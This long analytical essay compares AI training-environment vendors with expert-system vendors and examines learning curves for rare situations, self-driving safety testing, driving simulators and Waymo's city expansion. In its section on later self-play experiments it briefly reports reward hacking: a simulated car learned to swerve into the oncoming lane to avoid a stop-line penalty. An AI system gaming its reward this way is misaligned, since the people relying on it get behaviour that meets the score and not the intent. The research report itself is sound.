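The abandoned systems had mostly met their technical and financial goals. Gill found that the main problems were users who didn't accept the system, developers who left, trouble moving from development to maintenance, and changes in the company's priorities. The second and third are problems of upkeep, since a rule base is hard to maintain once the people who understand it have gone.

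*What makes expert systems survive over 10 years* (Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen, 2002) is a first-hand account of eight expert systems that Nokia started between 1986 and 1990. One of them, RFT, helped engineers design radio circuits. Its developers found it easy to build a prototype from experienced designers' rules but very hard to keep the rules up to date, and the Lisp version needed an expensive workstation. They rewrote the graphical interface in C++ for Windows, and engineers were still using that part about 15 years after the project began. Another system, DXCON, configured several hundred telephone exchanges, much as XCON configured computers. Nokia retired it around 1997 because the business it served had shrunk.

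Some companies never depended on a vendor. At a small conference in 1984, a United Airlines employee said the airline had built its own expert system for pricing flights and was gaining more than $100 million a year from it. The blogger behind Software Memories, who was there, wondered whether the speaker had misspoken. Banks and governments later adopted "business rules" software, which applies an organization's written procedures automatically, and bought most of it from former expert-system vendors. Harmon had heard that Wells Fargo had about 300 people working on such rules. But most of these rules came straight from rulebooks, so nobody had to interview an expert to get them.

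### Today's environment vendors

Barber and Denain report that contracts for environments are often worth six or seven figures a quarter. A start-up with five customers each paying $1 million a quarter would earn $20 million a year, about as much as IntelliCorp earned at its peak, without adjusting for inflation. The environment market as a whole is already larger than the market for expert-system tools was. The $1 billion that Anthropic reportedly discussed spending on environments in a year is nearly ten times what all American expert-system tool vendors earned in 1989, or three to four times as much after adjusting for inflation.

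Vendors have few large buyers, however, which makes it hard to decide whether to sell exclusively. At the usual premium for exclusive rights, a vendor that keeps the right to resell an environment needs four or five customers to earn as much as from one exclusive sale. Four or five may be most of the American developers that can afford to buy on this scale.

Vendors also have customers among Chinese developers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) summarizes investigations by Forbes and ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology. Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling companies, which pay people to produce and grade training material. The estimate came from two entrepreneurs who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance, and it covers all data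 labeling without a separate figure for environments. ChinaTalk linked nine vendors to work for Chinese developers and said it had reviewed data indicating that one of them, Mercor, sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba.

Data-labeling companies like Mercor, Surge and Turing are also the main competitors of environment start-ups. They already have thousands of contractors ("they have the guys", as one founder told Barber and Denain), so they can staff a project faster than a developer could hire for it. In July 2026 Mercor bought the environment start-up Deeptune (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*).

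Investors are still funding independent companies. Patronus AI raised $50 million in June 2026, and Plato, which pays professionals to recreate their jobs as simulations, raised $16 million in October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices where AI agents learn*). Bespoke Labs announced a $40 million raise in July, with backers including employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Those employees presumably have some idea of what their employers want to buy.

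Up to early December 2026, news about environment vendors mostly covered funding and acquisitions, with little sign of closures or falling prices. This isn't very reassuring, because start-ups can close quietly and vendors rarely publish their prices. Expert-system companies also raised money easily shortly before their troubles began. Around 1986, IntelliCorp sold about a quarter of its shares for $22 million in a sale that Morgan Stanley helped manage.

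### The old causes in the new market

The closest parallel is customers doing the work themselves. One founder told Barber and Denain there had been "substantially more in-housing" recently. A developer that builds its own environments avoids paying a vendor's margin and keeps its training priorities secret. Its employees already write software and train models, so it is much better prepared to do this than most expert-system customers were. Vendors selling coding and AI-research environments are therefore most at risk. A developer is less likely to employ many accountants or nurses, so vendors that can find and manage them should be safer.

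Cheap hardware is less of a threat to environment vendors than it was to expert-system vendors, because environments already run on ordinary servers. But a vendor that mainly sells hand-built copies of websites could be undercut if models learn to build good copies cheaply.

Pilots that never reach use are a less direct threat to environment vendors than they were to expert-system vendors. An AI developer can start training on an environment as soon as it arrives, without first persuading a cautious systems department. But the developer's own customers may still not put agents into use. Plato simulates work in customer support, accounting and healthcare administration, and developers will keep paying for such simulations only as long as they expect companies to use agents for that work.

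The cost of upkeep put customers off expert systems, but the need for upkeep may help environment vendors. Inference sold its shell once and then charged for maintenance, whereas an AI developer has to keep replacing tasks as its models outgrow them. But if a customer stops buying, the vendor has little to fall back on, because other developers' models may have outgrown last year's tasks too.

AI developers' spending could mislead vendors, as government orders misled Inference. Much of the money comes from investors, and some purchases are presumably experiments that won't be repeated. Still, developers are unlikely to stop buying just to save money, because environments cost little compared with computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026, and a shortage of good tasks would waste some of that.

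The greater danger is that developers decide more environments no longer improve their models. If they did, many vendors would lose most of their revenue at once, because they share the same few customers. But so far at least one vendor, Mercor, has reported encouraging results. In September it said that training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on 1,928 Mercor tasks raised the model's first-attempt success rate on 480 separate tasks from 16% to 27%. Mercor has an obvious interest in this result, which also doesn't show how much another 1,928 tasks would add.

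### What a collapse would show

If several environment vendors failed next year, that alone would be weak evidence against environment scaling. Developers might have moved the work in-house, switched to larger suppliers or started generating environments with their own models. In any of these cases, they could be training on more environments than before, just as companies kept using rules after the vendors of expert-system shells had gone out of business.

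Prices and quantities would be more informative than bankruptcies. If prices fell while developers used more environments, the likely cause would be cheaper supply. If prices and use both fell, and developers also closed their in-house environment teams, they would probably have decided that adding environments wasn't worth the effort. Outsiders can't see most of this, but job advertisements give some indication, and both Anthropic and xAI have advertised for people to build environments.

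Environments could also survive in a reduced form, as expert systems did. Rules lasted longest where someone had already written the procedures down, and people mostly gave up on capturing specialists' judgment. Similarly, AI developers could keep buying coding tasks that come with ready-made tests but give up on environments for law, medicine and office work. Some vendors could do well selling those coding tasks even if environment scaling had failed to produce models that can do most jobs.

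## How much does each added scenario buy when rare situations are many?

Mercor's test did not show how much each further batch of tasks would add. A simple calculation gives a pessimistic answer. It assumes that a system can handle only the specific situations someone has prepared it for, which was nearly true of expert systems.

### Collecting cases at random

We can rank the situations a system will meet from most common to rarest and give the *k*th a probability of *c*/*k*^*a*. The exponent *a* has to be above 1, or the probabilities would add up to infinity, and *c* is the number that makes them add up to 1. If *a* = 2, then *c* is about 0.61, so the most common situation accounts for 61% of cases, the tenth for 0.6% and the hundredth for 0.006%. With a smaller *a*, rare situations make up a larger share of cases.

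Suppose a developer collects *n* random cases from real use and prepares the system for each one. A situation with probability *p* appears in none of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, or roughly e^(−*np*). Situations with probability well above 1/*n* have almost certainly appeared, while those well below it almost certainly haven't. If the *k*th most common situation has probability *c*/*k*^*a*, the boundary is at *k* = (*cn*)^(1/*a*). With *a* = 2 and 10,000 cases, that is about the 78th situation, and the rarer situations have a combined probability of 0.78%.

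The boundary isn't sharp, so it is more accurate to multiply each situation's probability by its chance of never turning up and add the results, which gives 0.69%. In general, the unseen share falls in proportion to *n*^−(1−1/*a*), and for *a* = 2 it is about 0.69/√*n*. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, derived this kind of curve for a program that memorizes examples and can't generalize. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, gives the formula for the constant.

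When *a* = 2, the square root means that cutting the unseen share tenfold takes a hundred times as many cases. When *a* = 1.5, it takes a thousand times as many. With *a* = 2, the hundredth random case lowers the unseen share by about 0.035 percentage points, and the ten-thousandth lowers it by a thousandth of that. Progress is slow because of the tail of rare situations, not because cases are collected at random. If there were only 100 equally common situations, 1,000 random cases would leave just 0.004% unseen.

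Hutter also tried the memorizing program on the first 20,469 words of a book, where more than half of the distinct words appeared only once. A power law fitted its errors reasonably well at first, but later the errors fell faster than it predicted, because a book has a limited vocabulary. The number of rare situations in the real world is presumably limited too, but a project may use up its budget before it covers them all.

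### Choosing the commonest situations first

A developer that knew the ranking could prepare for the *N* most common situations without having to collect them. For *a* = 2, this leaves a share of about 0.61/*N* uncovered. The table compares the two approaches.

| Cases collected, or situations chosen | Random, *a* = 2 | Commonest first, *a* = 2 | Random, *a* = 1.5 | Commonest first, *a* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
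| 100 | 6.9% | 0.61% | 20% | 7.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.69% | 0.0061% | 4.4% | 0.77% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.069% | 0.000061% | 0.94% | 0.077% |

Choosing scenarios looks far better than collecting them at random, mostly because random collection repeats situations. With *a* = 2, 10,000 random cases contain only about 138 different situations. Choosing the 138 most common would leave 0.44% uncovered instead of 0.69%, a modest improvement. So random collection isn't bad if watching people work is cheap and building environments is expensive. Cutting the uncovered share tenfold takes a hundred times as much watching but only ten times as much building. Random collection is worst for a vendor that pays contractors to write up tasks from their own jobs, because the vendor pays for the repeats (though a model may benefit from seeing several versions of a common task).

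The cost depends heavily on *a*. At $1,000 a task and one task per situation, reducing the uncovered share to 0.1% would cost about $600,000 if *a* is 2 and about $590 million if *a* is 1.5. The larger figure is more than half of what Anthropic reportedly discussed spending on environments in a year.

Choosing the most common situations first also requires knowing which situations exist and how often each occurs. This is easy for the most common ones. But with *a* = 2, a developer would need about 16 million observations to see the thousandth most common situation ten times, and would already have encountered it by then. The developer could look at what customers already ask its models to do, but those records omit work that customers don't yet trust a model to do.

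Novikov works out the best mixture of training examples for a trainer who knows how often each situation occurs but must draw the examples at random from the chosen mixture. Suppose four situations make up 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of use. With only two examples, the best mixture leaves out the two rarest situations. With 20, it is fairly close to even and covers 99.8% of use on average, compared with 97.6% for a mixture that copies the real frequencies. A trainer with few examples should therefore ignore rare situations, while one with many should give them more than their natural share.

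### Estimating the unseen share

Nobody knows *a* for office work, but a developer can estimate the chance that the next case will be a new kind without it. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of cases observed. If 60 of 500 observed office jobs are of a kind that occurred only once, the next job has about a 12% chance of being a new kind.

The reason is that any of the 500 jobs could equally well have come last, and the last job was new when it arrived if and only if it was one of the 60. More formally, a situation with probability *p* turns up exactly once in *n* cases with probability *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1). Summing this over all situations and dividing by *n* gives the expected unseen share after *n* − 1 cases, whatever the shape of the tail.

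The estimate depends on how finely the observer sorts the cases. Counting "pivot table with merged cells" as its own kind of job produces more singletons, and so a larger estimated unseen share, than counting all pivot tables as one kind. The cases also have to come from the work the system will actually do. Because the result is only a total, it doesn't show what the missing situations are or how much harm they could do, which matters a great deal on a road.

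### Koopman's two examples

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, has argued since at least 2018 that road testing has this problem. Koopman (2018) imagines a car that encounters an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and a developer that drives it a billion miles and fixes everything that goes wrong.

If a car meets a surprise about once every million miles, a developer who drives it a billion miles sees about 1,000 surprises. With 100 equally common kinds of surprise, the developer sees each kind about ten times and with luck fixes them all. With 100,000 kinds, each occurs once in 100 billion miles, so nearly all of the 1,000 surprises are different, and together they cover just 1% of the kinds. Fixing all of them raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

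The two cars have the same safety record before the fixes, so developers can't tell from the failure rate alone whether fixing failures will help. Koopman concluded in the blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that driving, failing and fixing might never make a car acceptably safe. Developers would also have to generalize from the road data to whole classes of unusual situations, and the car would need to detect when it was in such a situation. More recently, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman called remote assistance "the unlikely hero" because a person can help with a situation that nobody prepared the car for. An office agent could similarly ask a colleague for help, if it noticed that it needed to.

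### Showing that a car is safe

Even a developer that had dealt with every rare situation would have trouble proving it. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013.

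If a car gets through one mile without a fatal crash with probability *R*, it gets through *n* miles with probability *R*^*n*. For 95% confidence, the run has to be so long that a car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would complete it only 5% of the time:

*R*^*n* = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(*R*)

Here *R* is 1 − 0.0000000109, which makes *n* about 3.0 / 0.0000000109, or 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving, during which about 96 people would be killed.

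A fleet of 3,000 cars could cover 275 million miles in five months, so the distance is less of an obstacle than it looked in 2016. Software changes are a bigger obstacle. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, called the RAND calculation dated and pointed out that any change in road conditions or any software update, which might come every week, could invalidate the experience gathered before it.

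The same formula applies to office agents. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails on fewer than 1% of tasks, a tester needs about 300 random tasks in a row without a failure. To show that it fails on fewer than 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000. Proving that the failure rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many tests, whereas achieving that rate by collecting cases at random takes a hundred times as many cases when *a* = 2.

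### Karpathy's nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described progress as a "march of nines" in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview Patel published in October 2025. In his account, a demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached the first nine, 99% is the second, and each further nine takes the same amount of work. He thought Tesla had got through two or three nines in his five years there. In about 2014, he took a perfect ride around Palo Alto in a Google car and thought self-driving was very close. But one ride is a tiny sample, so it would have included mostly common situations.

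The assumption that each added nine takes the same amount of work is much more optimistic than the heavy-tail calculation, though people often quote the nines as a warning. Under that assumption, going from 90% to 99.999% takes four times as much work as going from 90% to 99%. If the system has to meet each situation at random and *a* = 2, reaching 99.999% takes 100 million times as many cases as reaching 90%. Both could be true of the same company, because once its cars are on the road, collecting a hundred times as many miles may take little extra engineering, and some repairs will fix more than the one situation that prompted them.

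Patel objected that much of the delay in self-driving came from developing basic perception and common sense, such as understanding a person waving cars down the road. He said language models already have a lot of that, so moving one into a new kind of work might be more like taking a finished self-driving car to another city. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of this ability the models get without extra work, and said they still had many gaps.

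### How much error people will accept

Office work may not need to be as reliable as driving. In the trade publication Tech Brew (2026), Russell Ong, a product manager at a company that labels unusual driving data, said that many executives would be satisfied with 99.9% reliability, but that carmakers had learned they needed closer to 99.997%. Meeting the higher standard means failing about 33 times less often, which for *a* = 2 takes about 1,100 times as many random cases.

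A model that mishandles 1% of spreadsheet requests can still save time if someone looks over the results, and most mistakes in a spreadsheet can be undone. With *a* = 2, an unseen share of 1% takes about 4,800 random cases. The carmakers' 0.003% takes about 530 million. (This treats every unseen situation as a failure, which is too harsh on both systems.)

Karpathy doesn't think this tolerance for error extends to software in general. Mistakes in a hobby project are harmless, but a mistake in production code could expose the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people, and he called the possible damage "almost unbounded". An agent that can send payments or delete shared files carries a similar risk. So tolerance for error depends more on what the agent has permission to do and whether anyone checks first than on whether it works in an office.

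### When one skill covers many situations

A trained model may learn a skill from one situation and use it in many others, whereas the analysis so far assumes that each situation needs its own preparation. If so, the value of each added scenario depends on how many skills there are and how often the work requires each one.

Suppose office work needs only 20 skills, such as reading a table or recovering from an error, and uses them equally often. If each random case exercises one skill, 100 cases leave about 0.6% of skill use unpracticed, compared with 6.9% when each situation needs separate preparation and *a* = 2. Jobs that need five of these skills at once could require any of 15,504 combinations, far more than anyone would build environments for. The model needs practice in only the 20 skills if it can combine those it learned separately, but otherwise it needs practice in every combination.

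Combining skills also changes the shape of the learning curve. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts Hutter's memorizing program with networks that learn from data built out of layers of reusable rules. The learning curve for these networks is S-shaped, with error hardly moving at first and then dropping quickly once there are enough examples to work out the rules. If training environments behave this way, an added scenario could help very little for a long time and then a great deal, so an early plateau would be a poor reason to stop adding environments.

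### Skills can have a heavy tail too

There may be many skills, and some may be needed more often than others. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that a network's knowledge comes in separate pieces, called quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a procedure such as addition, and a network either has it or lacks it. If the *k*th quantum is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/*k*^*a*, and networks learn the most common quanta first, the earlier formulas apply again. A larger network can hold more quanta, so its error falls with size as in the table's most-common-first columns. A larger dataset has enough examples for the network to learn more quanta, so error falls with data as it does for random collection.

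They tested this on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, setting *a* to 1.4. In each subtask, a network received a string of 100 ones and zeros and had to compute whether the number of ones in three particular positions was odd or even. The networks learned each subtask quite suddenly, in rough order of frequency, but average error fell smoothly and about as fast as predicted.

The theory fit real language models less neatly. In the Pythia family, error in predicting text fell with model size at a rate that implies *a* = 1.083, although the largest of the seven models didn't fit the trend. Taken literally, that tail is so heavy that cutting the remaining error tenfold would take about a trillion times as many skills. Knowing many obscure facts helps a model predict web text, so the tail for spreadsheet work is probably lighter. But if the theory is right, a model that learns skills instead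 of situations can still face a heavier tail than the one in the *a* = 2 example. Most individual words also became easier to predict at several model sizes, which suggests that each prediction uses several skills, while the simple version of the theory allows only one.

Later work supports parts of the theory. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how quickly error falls during training. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models repeatedly on a limited amount of text and found that the shortage hurt large models more than small ones. The standard scaling formula can't reproduce this because it adds separate penalties for model size and data. A new formula fitted better than both the standard formula and the earlier quanta formula. It grew out of the skills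 theory but lets the two limits interact.

The theory's account of how skills combine is less developed. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticizes it for treating skills as independent. There is evidence that they aren't. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites an experiment in which language models learned component tasks before the tasks composed of them.

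A smooth power law is also weak evidence that skills have a heavy tail. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) cites experiments by Barkeshli and colleagues in which error followed a power law even though the training data contained no explicit power law. Novikov shows that three different mechanisms produce curves of the same shape, and concludes that nobody can infer a learner's structure from its learning curve.

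A developer could learn more by applying the Good–Turing count to a trained model's failures. Suppose a model fails on 200 of 10,000 real jobs, and engineers sort the failures by cause. If 150 of them come from five missing skills, a few well-chosen environments might remove most of the problem. If instead 190 have causes that occurred only once, about 1.9% of future jobs will fail for a reason nobody has seen yet, and the situation is much like that of Koopman's car with 100,000 kinds of surprise.

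## What could driving simulators supply, and what did they miss?

Some traffic situations are too rare on real roads for a car to practice them, and many are too dangerous to stage. In a simulator, a developer can run the same near miss a thousand times with small changes, and nobody gets hurt. A replica of Slack similarly lets a learner make mistakes with little harm, so driving simulators are the closest earlier counterpart of training environments.

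### Building a simulated drive

The simplest method is replay. The developer takes a recording of a real drive, puts new driving software in control of the recorded car, and has everyone else move exactly as they did in the recording. The traffic is real, but it can't react when the software does something the original driver didn't. If the software brakes for a cyclist whom the original driver passed, the van behind keeps to its recorded path and hits the car.

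Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues ran into this problem in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), so they separately counted the collisions that the tested car caused. They also found that training only against recordings prepared cars less well for traffic that reacts. Cars trained this way caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of replayed scenes, but in 0.8–1.2% of scenes where the other cars reacted.

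Developers can also write scenarios by hand. CARLA, an open simulator popular with researchers, has test routes with scripted events, such as a pedestrian who darts into the road. Somebody has to think of each event, as with an expert system's rules, but varying the details produces many versions of it. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator from the vehicle-software company Applied Intuition that uses recorded drives only for their road maps. It fills each map with a random mixture of parked cars, construction zones, crashed vehicles and jaywalkers, and varies the size and handling of the vehicles between runs. One map yields a practically endless number of scenes, but they all combine elements that the engineers chose.

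To make the other cars react, many simulators use a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model:

acceleration = *a* × [1 − (*v*/*v*₀)⁴ − (*s*\*/*s*)²]

Here *a* is the car's maximum acceleration, *v* its speed, *v*₀ the speed its driver wants, *s* the distance to the car ahead and *s*\* a safe distance. On an empty road, a car at half its desired speed accelerates at 94% of the maximum. If another car cuts in at half the safe distance, the last term becomes 4 and the car brakes at about three times *a*. Drivers simulated this way keep their distance reliably, but they never get distracted or wave anyone through.

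Simulators also differ in how much visual detail they render. CARLA renders camera images, which limits it to tens of frames per second. Others, such as TerraZero, treat each vehicle as a box with a position and a speed. TerraZero can compute 1.3 million moves by individual road users per second on one graphics processor. Reinforcement learning from scratch often needs billions of moves, so researchers who train this way usually use simulators that don't render camera images.

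### Scoring simulated drivers

Waymo runs a public contest for simulated road users. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023) defines realism as matching the full range of human behavior, which includes bad driving. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) explains that a contestant's simulator generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds of each recorded scene. The scorer uses these to estimate how probable the real outcome was. If the real driver slowed down and none of the 32 simulated ones did, the score for speed is low.

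The contest combines measures of motion, interaction with other road users and position on the road into one score between 0 and 1. Collisions count more heavily than most other measures, according to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026). *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports that SUMO, a traffic simulator whose drivers follow hand-written rules, scored 0.653 on the 2024 version of the contest.

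A realistic simulated driver isn't necessarily safe. The most realistic model that Cornelisse and colleagues tested had learned by imitating Waymo's recordings. It scored 0.755 for realism but caused collisions in 1.6% of replayed scenes, while their own model scored 0.725 and caused collisions in 0.7%.

### The gap between simulation and road

The reality gap is the difference between what happens in a simulator and what would happen on the road. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) distinguishes two ways it can spoil a test. A simulator that is too easy gives false confidence because it doesn't expose failures that the real car will have. A simulator can also raise false alarms, which lead engineers to spend time fixing faults that exist only in the simulation.

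Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and real driving. About three-quarters proposed ways to narrow it, often by making scenes or sensor images more realistic. Only 61 studies reported more than one of four kinds of measurement: what the sensors detect, how the software drives, how the vehicle moves and how safe the result is. That is a weak basis for trusting simulated tests, since making a simulated street look more realistic doesn't show that a car would pass and fail the same tests on a real street. Some earlier studies they cite found that the same driver-assistance system got different results in different simulators, and that failures found in simulation only partly recurred on physical vehicles.

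*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared tests run entirely in software, with a physical vehicle in a simulated world, with a mix of real and virtual surroundings, and in the real world. Some failures appeared in one kind of test but not another. The study traced these differences to the vehicle's physical response, its perception or its driving behavior. Mixing real and virtual surroundings made perception more realistic without making the tests less safe.

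The gap is a problem for training as well as testing. A driving policy is a network that chooses a car's actions. According to *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), most policies trained in simulators depend on information that only a simulator can provide, such as an exact overhead view of the traffic. They also learn how hard to steer from a simulated car, and a real car responds differently.

### Waymo's simulated miles

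By February 2026, Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles fully autonomously, and its software had driven "billions of miles in virtual worlds" (Waymo, 2026), or at least ten simulated miles for every real one. Waymo uses simulation to prepare the software for difficult situations before its cars encounter them, and to rerun real events with a different decision. For example, engineers can check whether a car that gave way could safely have gone first.

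A simulated mile may be far more useful than a real one because the developer can fill it with difficult situations, but it can't test how a car would handle a problem the simulator leaves out.

That month, the company announced the Waymo World Model, which is meant to leave out less. It is a neural network that generates what the car's cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with lasers) would detect as the car moves. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a huge and varied collection of videos, and trained it further to produce lidar data. Engineers can control the simulation by changing how the car drives, rearranging the road and traffic, or typing a description. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what a Waymo car would have sensed.

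The World Model addresses two weaknesses of older simulators. When a scene is reconstructed from recordings, the image breaks down if the simulated car strays too far from the original route, because no camera recorded the view from there. The World Model fills in that view. Most simulation models in the industry were also limited to training on their own company's drives, whereas Genie 3 was trained on videos of things a Waymo car may never have encountered. Waymo showed simulated encounters with a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a *Tyrannosaurus rex*.

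It is unclear whether the model's sensor data are accurate. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* reports that the announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluation. Waymo could compare the model's output with rare events its cars have recorded, but it has nothing to compare the output with when no car has recorded the event. Someone also has to think of asking for an elephant, so the model is probably more useful for simulating situations people have already imagined than for suggesting new ones.

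### 1.6 billion kilometers among boxes

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple took nearly the opposite approach. Their simulator, Gigaflow, had no camera images, scripted scenarios or recordings of human driving. The researchers stretched and flipped its eight small maps, which had 136 km of road in total, into 128 variants.

Gigaflow ran 38,400 of these worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. One neural network controlled every road user, a method called self-play, so the traffic became more skillful as the network learned. Each road user earned rewards for reaching its destinations and lost points for colliding, running red lights, leaving the road or driving roughly. The researchers varied the weights of these rewards and penalties between road users, so some drove cautiously, others ran red lights and a few drove against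 the traffic. None could observe what the others were rewarded for. Up to 5% occasionally failed to detect other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes braked hard for no reason.

Training covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving. It took less than ten days on eight graphics processors and cost less than $8,000, based on the researchers' estimate of under $5 per million kilometers. Because most driving is routine, the program discarded about 80% of the experience as adding little to learning. Some skills took a long time to develop. Cars merging out of a blocked lane still failed sometimes after 3 million km, but succeeded reliably by 90 million km.

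The researchers then tested the policy, without further training, on three public benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Test scenes | Gigaflow | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three route sets | Long simulated routes with scripted events | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan | Short scenes from recorded drives | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | Eight-second scenes from Waymo's recordings | 99.16 | at most 94.3 |

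The training maps were variants of CARLA's maps, so only nuPlan and Waymax tested the policy on unfamiliar roads. The Waymax score uses the researchers' own formula, though they applied it generously to the earlier systems. The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes. The researchers reviewed every collision and judged that the policy could have avoided five. Most of the others happened because a simulated car behaved impossibly or because the scene began with two road users overlapping. Four of the policy's 15 collisions in nuPlan involved pedestrians who followed their recorded paths into the car.

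The policy scored 0.62 on Waymo's realism test under the 2023 rules. The recorded human drives scored 0.72, and a policy that kept every road user stationary scored 0.50.

In the Gigaflow simulator, cars averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, whereas American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. The comparison is limited because Gigaflow's cars drove among copies of themselves, all set to drive cautiously, and the researchers had removed the random disturbances used in training. The policy also received the positions of nearby vehicles directly instead of having to find them in camera images, and it never drove a real car. According to *SPACeR* (2025), such policies may also drive too differently from people to coordinate safely with them on real roads.

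### What later experiments found

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen tried a similar method on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use the result in a real car. Their networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and scored about 30 on CARLA's main test routes, compared with Gigaflow's 93.

Many of the failures came from small differences between the rules of the two simulators. Of the 110 red-light violations the researchers examined, about 84% occurred because CARLA penalized a car that had crossed the stop line but wasn't fully inside the intersection when the light turned red, whereas the training simulator penalized only crossing the line on red. The other 16% were reward hacking. In training, the stop line covered only the lane entering the intersection, so the car learned to swerve into the oncoming lane and drive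 around the line.

Variation in training helped with a different mismatch. Sisask and colleagues randomly made each vehicle respond up to 10% more or less strongly to steering and acceleration, and did not include this change in the policy's inputs. Before they added this variation, their cars steered too much or too little in CARLA and made no meaningful progress.

Cornelisse and colleagues measured the value of variety more directly. They changed the number of recorded scenes that supplied road maps and starting positions for self-play, while keeping human driving data at 30 minutes. The share of replayed test scenes in which the policy caused a collision fell from 14% with 10 recorded scenes to 0.7% with 50,000. The human data helped too, since self-play without it had a 2.1% collision rate in their main comparison. On 200 especially difficult scenes, the policies trained with human data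 still caused collisions in 2.1–2.8%.

The benefit may come more from varied traffic than from self-play itself. In *DriveZero* (2026), a policy that also controlled up to ten of the surrounding vehicles during training did about as well on average as one that controlled only its own car.

### Copies of office software

Gigaflow had no construction zones, and the Tartu researchers gave their cars no reward for stopping at stop signs, so the cars stopped only when other traffic made it necessary. Similarly, in a replica of Slack, messages never fail to send and administrators never revoke the agent's access halfway through a job unless the vendor has built in these events or copied them from real records.

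Records of office work, like replayed drives, don't react to what the agent does. A log contains a colleague's answer to the question an employee asked, which may be useless if the agent asks something else. A vendor therefore needs simulated colleagues who react, and a language model can play them. But if they always answer promptly and know what they want, they will prepare the agent poorly for real colleagues, much as the Intelligent Driver Model prepares a self-driving car poorly for real traffic.

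More encouragingly, the driving experiments suggest that a copy doesn't have to be exact in every detail. Gigaflow represented road users as boxes between 0.8 and 7 meters long, so an elephant in the road would be another box of fairly ordinary size, though recognizing it would require a perception system, which Gigaflow left out. By analogy, a copy of Excel could have the wrong colors and still teach a model to analyze sales. Moving its buttons and changing its response times might even help, as varying the steering did. But a copy that failed to update totals, or let the model overwrite a locked file, would teach the model something false, much as the short stop lines did in Tartu.

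Small faults in a simulator also matter more as the learner improves. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that once their policy rarely crashed, very rare bugs, such as gaps of less than a millimeter between lanes, caused most of the remaining incidents. They repeatedly had to watch videos of the failures, fix the bugs and train again. A vendor that hastily generates a replica website could expect to do a lot of this work.

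Useful variety will probably take more work to create in a simulated office than it did on Gigaflow's roads. A program can create traffic worth practicing in by placing 150 boxes at random, but filling a spreadsheet with random numbers doesn't create a new accounting problem. A person or a model has to write different company rules, half-finished files and managers who contradict each other.

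## What does it cost a robotaxi service to enter a new city?

Waymo tests its software in simulators, but it still sends cars and staff to each new city for months before it carries passengers there. Its service opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by December 2026 it was carrying riders in 15 US metropolitan areas. Preparing the software for another city now seems fairly quick and cheap, but running the service costs much more. Unusual situations still cause failures in cities where Waymo has operated for years.

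### How Waymo widens its domain

An operational design domain is a combination of conditions, so the same street can be inside it on a dry afternoon and outside it during a flood. When Waymo enters a city, it starts with a few of these combinations and adds more later.

Waymo began mapping Denver's streets in September 2025 with employees behind the wheel. The employees later moved to the passenger seat, and eventually the cars drove around empty (Metzger, 2026, *We tried Denver's new Waymo self-driving taxis*). Employees could ride without a driver from about July 2026, and the first people from a public waiting list followed on September 1.

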